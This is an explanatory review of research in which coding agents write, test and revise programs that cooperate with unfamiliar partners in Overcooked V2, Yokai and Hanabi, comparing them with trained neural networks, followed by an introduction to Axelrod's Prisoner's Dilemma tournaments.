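The code agents in the small games wrote each program in one reply, without running it. Chirra and colleagues gave newer models a programmer's tools and up to two hours to test and rewrite their programs. The finished programs then played with strangers in two much larger cooperative games, the cooking game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai. Neural networks trained with earlier methods do badly with unfamiliar partners in both games. In one Overcooked V2 kitchen, the best earlier method scored 23 in cross-play, while programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 218.

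### A kitchen where only one cook can read the order

In the original Overcooked, two players move around a small grid, carry ingredients to a pot, put the finished soup on a plate and deliver it. Both see the whole kitchen and share the reward. The game became a popular test of cooperation with strangers because networks trained by self-play often failed with new partners.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that these failures arose largely because the networks had never practised the positions an unfamiliar partner got them into, and that most had little to do with conventions. They again trained networks by self-play, but started the training games from positions that had come up when separately trained networks played together. This raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140 in a layout called Counter Circuit, and from 138 to 193 in another called Forced Coordination.

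Gessler and colleagues therefore built a version in which players depend on each other for information. Overcooked V2 has several recipes and picks one at random. A display shows the chosen recipe, but each player sees only nearby squares, and the layouts let only one of the two see the display. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a team that guesses can finish with a negative score.

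The layouts come in three kinds, which differ in how the informed player can pass on the recipe:

- **Grounded Coordination** has a button that shows the recipe to the other player for a short time, at a cost of 5 points. It is a longer version of Cat & Dog, with the button in place of removing the wall.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button. The informed player can signal only by moving around or leaving items on counters. Players do find out when a delivery is correct, so they can work out a code as they go.
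- **Demo Cook** offers neither a button nor feedback. The informed player has to show the recipe by starting to cook it.

Each kind has a simple layout and a more complex one. Training networks on more positions no longer closes the gap between self-play and cross-play. In the simple Grounded Coordination layout, networks trained this way scored 156 in self-play and −17 in cross-play.

### Sorting cards that nobody can see

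In Yokai, two players sort face-down cards by colour without talking. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a new hint or places one on a card. A hint names one or more colours, and a card with a hint on it can't move again. At the start of a turn, a player who thinks the cards of each colour form a single connected group can end the game.

Each player sees which cards the other has looked at, but not their colours, so players also communicate by moving cards. If your partner looks at two cards and puts them side by side, the cards are probably the same colour.

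*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) proposed Yokai as a test because networks trained from different random seeds had become nearly perfect at playing Hanabi together, which left little room to measure progress. Chirra and colleagues use a nine-card version with perfect memory, a nine-card version with imperfect memory, and a sixteen-card version with perfect memory. With imperfect memory, players have to keep track of the colours they have seen.

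### Two hours to write, test and rewrite

A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run code. Chirra and colleagues used each company's standard product, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, without adapting it to the games.

The agent starts every run in an empty workspace and is given a description of the rules, a template for the program, and a tool that plays games between copies of the program. It has no internet access and can't read the simulator's source code. It writes a program, looks at the scores, and revises. For each revision, it must record in a ledger what it expected, what happened, and why it kept or rejected the change. The run ends when the agent stops or when two hours are up, and the program it has selected by then plays all the scored games without further help from the model.

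The instructions tell the agent to maximize expected reward with independently written partners, and say that it cannot measure this during the run. They describe self-play as a check on basic competence and warn against private conventions.

Each model completed six runs per game, and no run had access to another's work. Chirra and colleagues reworded the prompt for each run so that programs couldn't agree just because their prompts were identical. Pairing each program with the five others in both roles gives 30 pairings, and each pairing played 1,024 games. That many games makes each pairing's score precise, but six programs are a small sample of what a model might write.

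The feedback came only from self-play, but an agent could also write its own partners to stand in for strangers. According to the ledger from one run on the simple Test-Time layout, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several partners that used different codes and played 32 games with each. Some partners could not read the program's two-marker signal, so the agent changed the program to try another signal whenever the cook did nothing or picked the wrong ingredient.

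Next, the agent tested partners that moved at half speed, to make sure that slowness would not trigger needless changes of signal. It also limited the cook to two guesses when no signal came. This safeguard lowered the score with one invented partner from 165 to 153, but the agent kept it. According to the ledger, the program still could not work with a partner that signalled by the number of markers.

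### Scores with unfamiliar partners

The table gives self-play first and inter-seed cross-play second. The earlier methods are all ways of training neural networks: plain self-play, self-play from varied positions, Other-Play, and three methods that train a network with a population of partners.

| Game | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
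| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 207 / 174 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 185 / 162 | 202 / 193 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 149 / 129 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 152 / 133 | 147 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 7 | 180 / 155 | 172 / 168 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 23 | 214 / 202 | 209 / 120 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
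| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.9 / 4.7 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.9 / 4.3 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 6.3 / 5.1 | 6.1 / 4.2 | 8.2 / 8.0 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

In Overcooked V2, all four models beat the best earlier cross-play score on every layout by at least 47 points, which is worth more than two correct dishes per game. In Yokai, they also beat the best earlier score in every case except one: GPT-5.6 Sol is level with Other-Play when it has nine cards and perfect memory.

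The comparison favours the language models in some ways. The networks start with no knowledge and learn only from rewards, whereas the models are given the rules and start with a lot of knowledge about kitchens, card games and programming. Some of the networks' failures still come from unfamiliar positions rather than clashing conventions. In the simple Demo Cook layout, training the networks on more positions raised their cross-play score from 36 to 112. A program that calculates its route from whatever square it is on is less likely to have this problem.

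In the simple Grounded layout, programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 score almost exactly as well with strangers as in self-play, probably because the button makes a private code unnecessary. Networks trained by plain self-play score 154 with their own partners, more than most of the models' programs, but −55 with strangers. They avoid losing points for pressing the button by using signals that strangers don't understand. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs may also use such signals to a small extent, since they score 149 in self-play and 129 in cross-play.

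The wide Test-Time layout has the highest self-play scores and also the largest drops when a program is paired with one from another run of the same model. The drop is 89 points for Claude Opus 5 and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Opus 5 drops only 4 points in the simple version, which also lacks a button, so having to form a code during play can't fully explain the larger drop.

In Yokai, going from nine cards to sixteen hardly affects agreement between programs by the two strongest models, but the gap grows from 0.2 to 1.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.4 to 1.9 for Claude Opus 5. With imperfect memory, the networks fail almost completely, but most of the programs are little affected. This is probably because a program can store a colour in a variable, while a network has to learn to remember it. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in the imperfect-memory version, below GPT-6 Astra's 6.5 and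 Claude Fable 5.1's 6.9, though the human average is only a rough guide because it comes from just 25 games.

Programs written by different models also cooperated well. Chirra and colleagues report that in every Overcooked V2 and Yokai setting, programs from different models scored higher together than agents from separate training runs of the best earlier method. Some pairs still did clearly worse than in self-play. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair.

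Models that did well with their own programs mostly also did well with other models' programs. Chirra and colleagues ranked seven models in eleven settings, including Hanabi. Claude Fable 5.1's average rank was 1.7 when its programs met each other and 1.9 when they met programs by other models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest, averaged 6.8 and 7.0. But in Cat & Dog, agreement between a model's own runs was a poor predictor of how well it did with other models.

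### How the programs handle a misunderstanding

Unlike most programs in the small games, several of those that Chirra and colleagues reproduce contain code for finding out what the partner means.

One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs for the wide Test-Time layout does this only when it plays the cook. As the player who can see the order, it always stands on the left facing left for the first recipe, and on the right facing right for the second. As the cook, it allows for a partner that signals differently. It keeps a probability for each of 17 possible explanations of the partner's behaviour, such as that the partner signals the recipe by where it stands, by which way it faces, or not at all. It updates these probabilities by watching how the partner's behaviour changes around each delivery, and uses them to choose the next dish.

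GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for the simple Test-Time layout in which both roles adapt. The sender puts a marker on a counter and records which ingredient the cook adds to the pot. It reuses markers that worked and tries another if the cook leaves the pot empty for too long. If the cook starts to read a marker differently, the sender discards its records and starts again. The cook treats a marker that changes halfway through a dish as a correction. It then reverses its reading of the markers and can set the unwanted dish aside instead of delivering it.

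When two players both adapt, each can keep changing in response to the other, as happened in Permuted Levers. One of Claude Fable 5.1's senders reduces this risk by changing its code at most four times per game.

GPT-6 Astra's program for sixteen-card Yokai uses the partner's moves as evidence about the cards' colours. When the partner puts together two cards that the partner has looked at, the program raises its estimate that their colours match. This estimate affects where the program moves cards but never replaces a known colour. The program also prioritises looking at cards the partner has just moved. It ends the game only when every colour is certain, ignoring these estimates.

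These examples show that the programs can adapt, but not how much adapting adds to the scores, because Chirra and colleagues did not remove the features one at a time to measure their effect. They also used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the code, including programs it had written.

### Had the models seen these games before?

A language model's training data may include papers about Overcooked V2, in which case the model could score well by remembering what works. To check this, Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name and draw the six layouts, explain what makes each one difficult, and suggest a strategy. Another model graded the answers.

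GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named them all, but none of the four models drew a layout exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.66 overall and GPT-6 Astra 0.10. Yet their programs were almost equally good, averaging about 175 and 170 in cross-play over the six layouts. If success depended mainly on remembering the benchmark, the gap between their cross-play scores should be much larger. Still, a model may use knowledge that it can't recite on request.

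Chirra and colleagues also designed two new layouts, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which had no published solutions. These are more open-ended than the original layouts, each of which tests one kind of coordination.

| Program or network | Block Grid | Pipeline Cook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 / 45 | 64 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |
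| Neural network trained by self-play | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |

In Block Grid, the networks play better with their own partners than any of the programs do, but lose about two-thirds of their score with strangers. The programs keep most of their score with strangers and also work well with programs written by other models.

In Pipeline Cook, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs subtracts whatever its partner is carrying from the list of ingredients still needed. When the players block each other, a player with a finished dish goes ahead of one with a raw ingredient or an empty plate. The program uses seat numbers only if they are carrying equally important things. What a player carries is a better tie-breaker than the "left goes first" rules of Narrow Tunnel, because an independent programmer could plausibly choose the same one.

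The new layouts rule out copying a remembered solution, but not a general familiarity with Overcooked, which researchers have studied for years. Chirra and colleagues ran no similar checks for Yokai.

### What the model adds and what revision adds

Three OpenAI models wrote programs in three ways. In the first, copied from Hayler and colleagues, the model received all the instructions at once and replied with a finished program. The second used the first program that a coding agent submitted for testing, before it saw any scores. The third used the program it selected after revision. These are the average cross-play scores over the six original Overcooked V2 layouts:

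| Model | One reply | First draft with tools | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −40 | −43 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 113 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 152 | 119 | 170 |

Using a better model and revising more both improve scores. The programs GPT-6 Astra writes in one reply score almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's revised programs. Astra's one-reply programs also beat the strongest neural networks in nine of ten settings across Overcooked V2, Yokai and Hanabi. Revision helps the weaker models most. GPT-5.6 Luna's averages before revision are negative because each includes one layout where its programs scored below −300.

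Across the ten settings and three models, revised programs scored higher than first drafts in all 30 comparisons, and higher than one-reply programs in 25. First drafts beat one-reply programs in only eight. For example, GPT-6 Astra's first drafts for the wide Test-Time layout averaged 36 in cross-play, while its one-reply programs averaged 185. Chirra and colleagues take the first drafts' results as a sign that tools alone don't reliably improve coordination. But an agent that expects to revise has little reason to perfect its first draft, so the comparison is not a fair test of the tools.

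Revision based on self-play can also lower cross-play scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-reply programs for the simple Grounded layout scored 130 in both self-play and cross-play. After revision, self-play rose to 149 and cross-play fell to 129. In the wide Test-Time layout, revision raised GPT-6 Astra's self-play from 190 to 214, while cross-play fell from 185 to 177. These drops are small, and in most games both scores rose, but they show that an agent can spend its time improving how a program plays with itself without improving how it plays with others.

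The results depend on the instructions. In another test, Chirra and colleagues kept the model, tools and time limit the same but asked for the highest possible self-play score. More capable models had higher self-play scores and wider gaps between their self-play and cross-play scores. The same models achieved higher cross-play scores when asked for programs that work with strangers. So greater ability makes a model better at whichever goal it is given, including writing programs that depend on a private code.

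This test also helps explain why weaker models do worse with strangers. Some of them reached self-play scores above the cross-play scores of stronger models, so they can evidently write a program that runs a kitchen. They have more trouble writing one that works with a partner they have never seen.

The difference is clearest where players have to form a code during the game. In the simple Test-Time layout, the five weaker models had cross-play scores of 8 (GPT-5.6 Luna), 33 (GPT-5.5), 53 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), 57 (Claude Sonnet 5) and 95 (Kimi K3.1 Pro), while the four strongest models all scored at least 155. In the simple Grounded layout, where players can use the button, the five weaker models scored between 82 and 130. Three of the five also played sixteen-card Yokai, and none of them reached 1 point in cross-play.

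### Why the small games went so differently

These results differ from those of Hayler and colleagues, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to newer models and repeated revision. Their comparison of the three ways of writing programs supports both explanations. A different research group or a missing instruction doesn't explain the difference, since the two teams overlap and both told the models that their programs would meet independently written partners.

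But the games changed too. Chirra and colleagues tried the one-reply method in their own, larger games but did not rerun any of the nine small games. Nobody has yet shown that coding agents remove the wall in Cat & Dog.

In some ways, the larger games are more forgiving. A pair that misunderstands each other in Cat & Dog loses 10 points and the game is over. In a kitchen, a wrong dish costs 20 points, but the players can correct their code and go on to deliver ten good ones. The safe option is also cheaper. Suppose the cook has probability p of reading a free signal correctly. Ignoring time and anything the players learn for later, the average reward for one dish is

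20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20

Pressing the button and then cooking the right dish earns 20 − 5 = 15. A signal with no penalty is better only if p is above 0.875. The threshold is lower in Cat & Dog, at 0.75, because removing the wall deducts half the reward for a correct guess, while pressing the button deducts a quarter of the reward for a correct dish.

Both teams tested GPT-5.6 Sol. As a text agent in Cat & Dog, it rarely removed the wall. When it wrote programs in a single reply for the simple Grounded layout, all six worked together perfectly, as one would expect if they all relied on the button. Neither test involved revision, so the difference must come from the game or from writing a whole program instead of choosing a single move.

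Ad-Hoc Conventions would be the most informative small game to rerun. Its ten rounds give players time to notice a misunderstanding and recover. If coding agents now did well there but still relied on their partner guessing what the light means in Cat & Dog, they would be good at repairing misunderstandings. If they removed the wall in Cat & Dog instead of using the light, they would also have learned to recognise when no shared code exists.

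Shared training data may also lead the programs to agree, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text and code and may pick up the same habits. The programs for the simple Test-Time layout contain hints of this. Claude Fable 5.1's sender always uses the top counter for the first recipe. One of GPT-6 Astra's senders starts with what a comment in the code calls "the spatially aligned code", and changes it only if the cook responds wrongly. If both models tend to match recipes to positions in the same way, some of their success comes from a shared first guess rather than from adapting.

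Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge may help, and note that people also rely on a common understanding when they cooperate with strangers. Shared knowledge is a real advantage when the partners are other language models, but that advantage may disappear with partners who have different habits. One could measure its effect by giving each player different labels for the recipes and ingredients, as Permuted Levers does with its levers. Chirra and colleagues reworded the prompts between runs but did not change the task specification.

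## Hanabi: following conventions that partners agreed on in advance

In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, players have to guess or work out what a partner's signals mean. People often avoid this problem by agreeing on the signals first. Hanabi players, for example, agree on how to read each other's hints, even if they have never played together. Chirra and colleagues tested whether coding agents can use such an agreement. They gave the agents a set of written conventions that people use in Hanabi, then paired the programs the agents wrote with bots that play in the same style.

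### The rules and the score

In Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** This costs one of the team's eight tokens. The hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand.
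- **Discard a card.** This wins back a token.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card in its colour's stack, it stays there. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

Playing a 5 also wins back a token. The score is the number of cards on the stacks at the end. The maximum is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible, and a team that loses all its lives scores 0.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. People averaged 23.09 in these games. The lowest score is 1, so the collection probably leaves out games in which the players lost all their lives, which would make the average slightly too high.

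Lost games sharply lower the average score. In one of Dizdarević and colleagues' tests, a network trained with Other-Play had a median score of 19 but an average of 13.91.

### Why hints need conventions

A hint reveals a card's colour or its number. A player usually needs both to be certain, but there aren't enough hints for that. A team that plays all 25 cards can make at most 17 discards before the deck runs out. Even with the tokens earned by playing 5s, that allows fewer than 30 hints, or little more than one per card. In the games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected, human players knew on average fewer than one of a card's two properties when they played it.

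Hanabi players interpret a hint by asking why their partner gave it. If Alice spends a token to tell Bob that one of his cards is a 4, she may want him to play it now or to keep it for later. If Bob guesses wrong, the team loses a life or a card it needs.

The H-Group, an online community of Hanabi players that started in 2016, settles such questions with written rules. H-Group's *About* explains that members agree on these conventions at the start of a game, and that they began writing them down as the list grew. The group sorts them into levels, and H-Group's *Learning Path* tells newer players to say which level they want before the game starts. Chirra and colleagues used Level 1, the beginners' rules.

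At this level, each hint carries a message about only one card, called its focus. The "chop" is the oldest card in a hand that no hint has touched, and players normally discard it next. If a hint touches the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the newest of the cards that the hint touches for the first time.

The message is either "play this card" or "don't discard this card". H-Group's *Save Clues* allows the second message only for a card on the chop, and only if the card is a 5, a 2 whose other copy nobody can see, or the last remaining copy of a card the team still needs.

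### One hint, step by step

In an example from H-Group, Bob's oldest card is a 5 he already has a hint about, so his chop is the second-oldest card. Alice tells him that this card is blue. The blue stack has reached 1, and one blue 4 is in the discard pile.

Taken literally, the hint leaves the card's number open. Bob can narrow it down by asking which blue cards Alice would have had a reason to point out:

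- A blue 1 is useless, because the stack already has one.
- A blue 2 is playable now.
- A blue 3 is neither playable nor in danger, because there is another copy.
- A blue 4 is not playable yet, but it would be the last copy.
- A blue 5 would need saving too, but the rules require Alice to save it by naming its number.

So the card is either a blue 2 that Alice wants him to play or a blue 4 that she wants him to keep. Playing a 4 now would lose the team a life and the card, and discarding it would make a perfect score impossible. Bob keeps the card, notes both possibilities and discards a different card.

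### Two kinds of test partner

Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with two kinds of bot. The AH2AC2 bots, named after Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge, are neural networks that learned from the hanab.live games, whose players follow H-group conventions but mix techniques from different levels.

Dizdarević and colleagues first trained a network for each bot to imitate people by predicting a person's next move from everything that person had seen so far. Networks that only imitate people play badly in positions that people rarely reach, and the two imitation networks for two-player games scored 0 in 11% and 18% of their self-play games. Each network then played billions of moves with itself to raise its score, with a penalty for departing from the moves the imitation network would make. The two finished bots average 22.55 and 22.97 in self-play and almost never lose all their lives.

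In human games that the bots had not trained on, they picked the same move as the person 63% of the time, compared with 33% for a similar network trained without the penalty. Dizdarević and colleagues also checked every move in one game between the bots and found that 88% followed H-group conventions. One game is a small sample, but many of the mistakes looked human, such as applying a convention where it didn't fit.

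The Will-Hanabi bot is a hand-written program that follows the H-group conventions. Its developers designed it to play with people on hanab.live (will-hanabi-bot, *hanabi-bot*). It can cope with some weak moves, but it relies on its partner to follow the conventions and does not learn during a game. Chirra and colleagues set it to Level 1, where it averages 21.05 points in self-play.

Results with either kind of bot may not carry over to human partners. Dizdarević and colleagues write that only games with live players could fully validate their bots, and they leave those games for future work. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

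### Scores with and without the written rules

The coding agents worked as they had for Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In half of the experiments, they received only the rules of Hanabi. In the other half, they also received the Level 1 documentation, with its worked examples, and were told in the prompt that their partners would follow the same conventions.

In the rows for language models, the first number is the score without the conventions and the second is the score with them.

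| Player | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network rewarded for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Network trained by off-belief learning (OBL L4) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 / 18.59 | 18.74 / 18.26 | 15.53 / 16.92 | 7.42 / 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.00 / 20.05 | 19.35 / 19.09 | 18.60 / 17.75 | 12.38 / 18.21 |
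| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 / 21.53 | 19.43 / 21.11 | 17.02 / 17.87 | 12.09 / 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 / 21.81 | 19.50 / 20.80 | 19.34 / 18.17 | 14.87 / 20.25 |

OBL L4 is a later stage of the method that removed the wall in Cat & Dog. The method repeats its training in levels, and at each level the network interprets its partner's moves as if the network from the level below had made them.

The written rules make by far the largest difference when the partner is the Will-Hanabi bot. All four models score at least 18 with the rules, and Claude Fable 5.1's 20.25 is close to the bot's self-play score. The trained networks score only about 5 with the bot, although they play almost perfectly with each other. This is probably because the bot interprets many of their hints as requests to play a card, and loses lives on cards it was not meant to play.

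Even without the written rules, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87, nearly three times OBL L4's score. Some of this may come from remembering the conventions, since four models that Chirra and colleagues quizzed on the Level 1 conventions earned between 83% and 89% of the points. One program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without the written rules uses the word "chop" for the card its partner is likely to discard next. But a good programmer could also work out parts of the H-group system independently, such as protecting the last copy of a card.

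The conventions made no clear difference to scores with the AH2AC2 bots. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 19.34 to 18.17 and Claude Opus 5's also fell, while the two OpenAI models improved slightly. With only six programs per condition, most of these changes could be due to chance. The results did become more consistent from run to run, especially for the OpenAI models. One possible reason the scores didn't rise is that the AH2AC2 bots learned from people who also use more advanced conventions, so a program that knows only Level 1 will misread some of the bots' moves.

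Weaker models often scored lower with the conventions. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score dropped from 13.82 to 1.54, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.80 to 11.47. A faulty version of a complicated rule can be worse than no rule, because it may lead the program to play the wrong card. Claude Sonnet 5's score with the Will-Hanabi bot still rose from 6.02 to 12.79, so its programs had implemented some of the conventions even though they played worse with each other.

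Text agents had struggled to use the same conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a much older model, choose every move in games with the AH2AC2 bots. Describing the conventions to the model raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91, but its median stayed at 0. The test had only 100 games, and because the models are from different generations, it is impossible to tell how much the programs gained from being code.

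### How a program applies the conventions

One of GPT-6 Astra's programs handles an ambiguous hint much as Bob does. It lists the cards that would make the hint a request to play or a request to save, then removes any that contradict the literal information. If neither reading fits, it checks whether the hint could mean that it should play another card first. For example, a hint about a red 3 may mean that one of the program's previously hinted cards is the red 2, which must be played first.

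The program also keeps a model of what its partner believes about the partner's own hand. Since it can see that hand, it can check the model against the real cards. If they conflict, it discards the inferred meaning and keeps only the hints' literal content.

The program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without the documentation uses a simpler safeguard. It gives extra weight to the possibility that a hinted card is playable, but reduces this weight the first time playing such a card loses a life and removes it the second time. For each possible hint, it also predicts which card its partner would discard next, and favours hints that make the partner less likely to discard an important card.

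### Why trained networks still score higher

In self-play and inter-seed cross-play, the programs in the table score about 18 to 22, while the strongest networks score about 24. Hanabi was the only setting where GPT-6 Astra's one-reply programs did not beat the best network. Further testing and rewriting raised their cross-play score only slightly, from 18.91 to 19.43.

Chirra and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because it is hard to write code for beliefs that depend on a long history of play. For instance, Bob can learn from hints that Alice didn't give. If she has had tokens to spare for several turns and never pointed out his newest card, it probably isn't playable. To use this evidence properly, a program has to consider what Alice could see on each of those turns, what else she might have needed to do, and what she thought Bob already knew. It may also have to reinterpret all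 of this evidence after a later hint.

A programmer has to anticipate these cases and write rules for them. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one turn to the next, can instead play billions of moves and learn which parts of the history matter.

The explanation is plausible, but Chirra and colleagues did not test it directly. Storing the history is probably not the problem, since programs did well in the version of Yokai that requires players to remember colours. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also score higher because they develop more efficient private codes during training. This would help explain why the network rewarded for randomness does so well with its own kind but so badly with both kinds of bot.

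### Combining a program with a trained network

Chirra and colleagues then used the programs as teachers. They trained a recurrent network through self-play, and for each position it reached, they also calculated which move a program written with the conventions would make. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ L_CE(θ)

L_CE(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a_code | τ)]

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, and L_SP is the self-play term, which falls as the network's score rises. τ is the history the player has seen, a_code is the program's move, and π_θ(a_code | τ) is the probability the network gives that move. E is an average over the positions that come up in play.

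The second term is a penalty for disagreeing with the program. Chirra and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.2. The weighted penalty is about 0.02 if the network gives the program's move a probability of 90%, and about 0.46 if the probability is 10%. The network can still choose a different move if that move improves the score enough to outweigh the penalty. Dizdarević and colleagues built the AH2AC2 bots similarly, but with a copy of human play in place of the program.

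| Player | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

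The "network alone" is the network rewarded for randomness, trained by the same method but without the program. Adding GPT-6 Astra's programs lowered its score by 0.2 to 0.3 points with partners of the same kind, but raised it by about 10 points with the AH2AC2 bots and by more than 17 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The conventions seem to come from the program, and the skill in using them from self-play.

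Both hybrids score higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself. They can do this because they follow enough of its conventions to be understood and otherwise play better than it does.

The hybrids also do better with the AH2AC2 bots than the programs they learned from do. This suggests that the programs' trouble with those bots came more from applying the conventions too rigidly than from the conventions themselves. The hybrids' lead over earlier methods is less certain. Chirra and colleagues measured OBL L4 at 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots, but Dizdarević and colleagues had measured it at 21.04, which is slightly above one hybrid's score and less than a point below the other's.

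A hybrid improves on the original program, but it is a neural network, so nobody can read and check its strategy as they could the program's.

### Three to five players

With more players, the written conventions remained just as useful. These are the scores with the Will-Hanabi bot:

| Player | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by self-play | 7.18 | 8.85 | 11.94 |
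| GPT-6 Astra without conventions | 11.94 | 14.34 | 15.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra with conventions | 22.72 | 22.40 | 20.91 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's programs | 22.91 | 22.28 | 20.03 |

With the conventions, GPT-6.1 Sol's programs scored within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's. The hybrid's advantage over the program disappeared with four players. With five, the program did better, although the hybrid still had the higher self-play score (23.16 against 21.75).

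A third player also allows a move called the finesse. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, Bob's newest card is a red 2 that nobody has hinted at, and Cathy holds a red 3. Alice tells Cathy that this card is red. Under the rules in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, this hint means the team can play Cathy's card once any missing cards are down. Bob sees the red 3 and knows that a red 2 has to come first. If he can't see one in another hand and none of his hinted cards could be it, he plays his newest unhinted card without knowing what it is. Cathy then plays the red 3, so the team has played two cards from one hint.

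Chirra and colleagues counted how often players used this move in three-player games:

| Player | Gave the hint when possible | Completed the finesse |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by self-play | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra without conventions | 0.35% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with conventions | 43% | 32% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with conventions | 58% | 43% |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's programs | 59% | 45% |
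| Hybrid using GPT-6.1 Sol's programs | 71% | 55% |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 57% | 48% |

Both columns show percentages of the turns on which a finesse was available. An earlier project produced finesses with a search method designed specifically for Hanabi, whereas these programs learned the move from a written description.

The finesse contributes little to the scores because an opportunity came up on fewer than 0.4% of turns, or roughly once every four or five games at the three-player human average of about 58 turns per game. The network trained by self-play never used it and still had the highest three-player self-play score, 24.66. But the move is a demanding test of whether a program follows the conventions, because Bob has to risk a life on a card he knows nothing about, trusting that Alice's hint to someone else was also meant for him.

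## Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments between generated strategies

In Hanabi and Overcooked V2, whatever helps one player helps the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, has no such shared reward. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. This table gives the row player's points first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
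| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the opponent does (5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects). But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In the iterated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so a player can respond to what the opponent did earlier. Cooperating can then earn a player more points overall, because defecting now may lose points later. Steady cooperation is the best a pair can do together, since taking turns exploiting each other averages only 2.5 points per round.

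### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, long before language models existed, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, and 14 of them entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The program with the highest total score won.

Tit-for-Tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It therefore never defects first, punishes a defection in the next round, and returns to cooperating once the opponent does.

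Tit-for-Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, since it defects only after the opponent has. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, point out that in the first tournament it ranked last by number of matches won. The program that won the most matches came eleventh on points. Tit-for-Tat finished first on points because both players tended to score well in its matches.

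Tit-for-Tat also won a second tournament with 63 programs, in which players did not know how long a match would last. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won 63% of the repeats.

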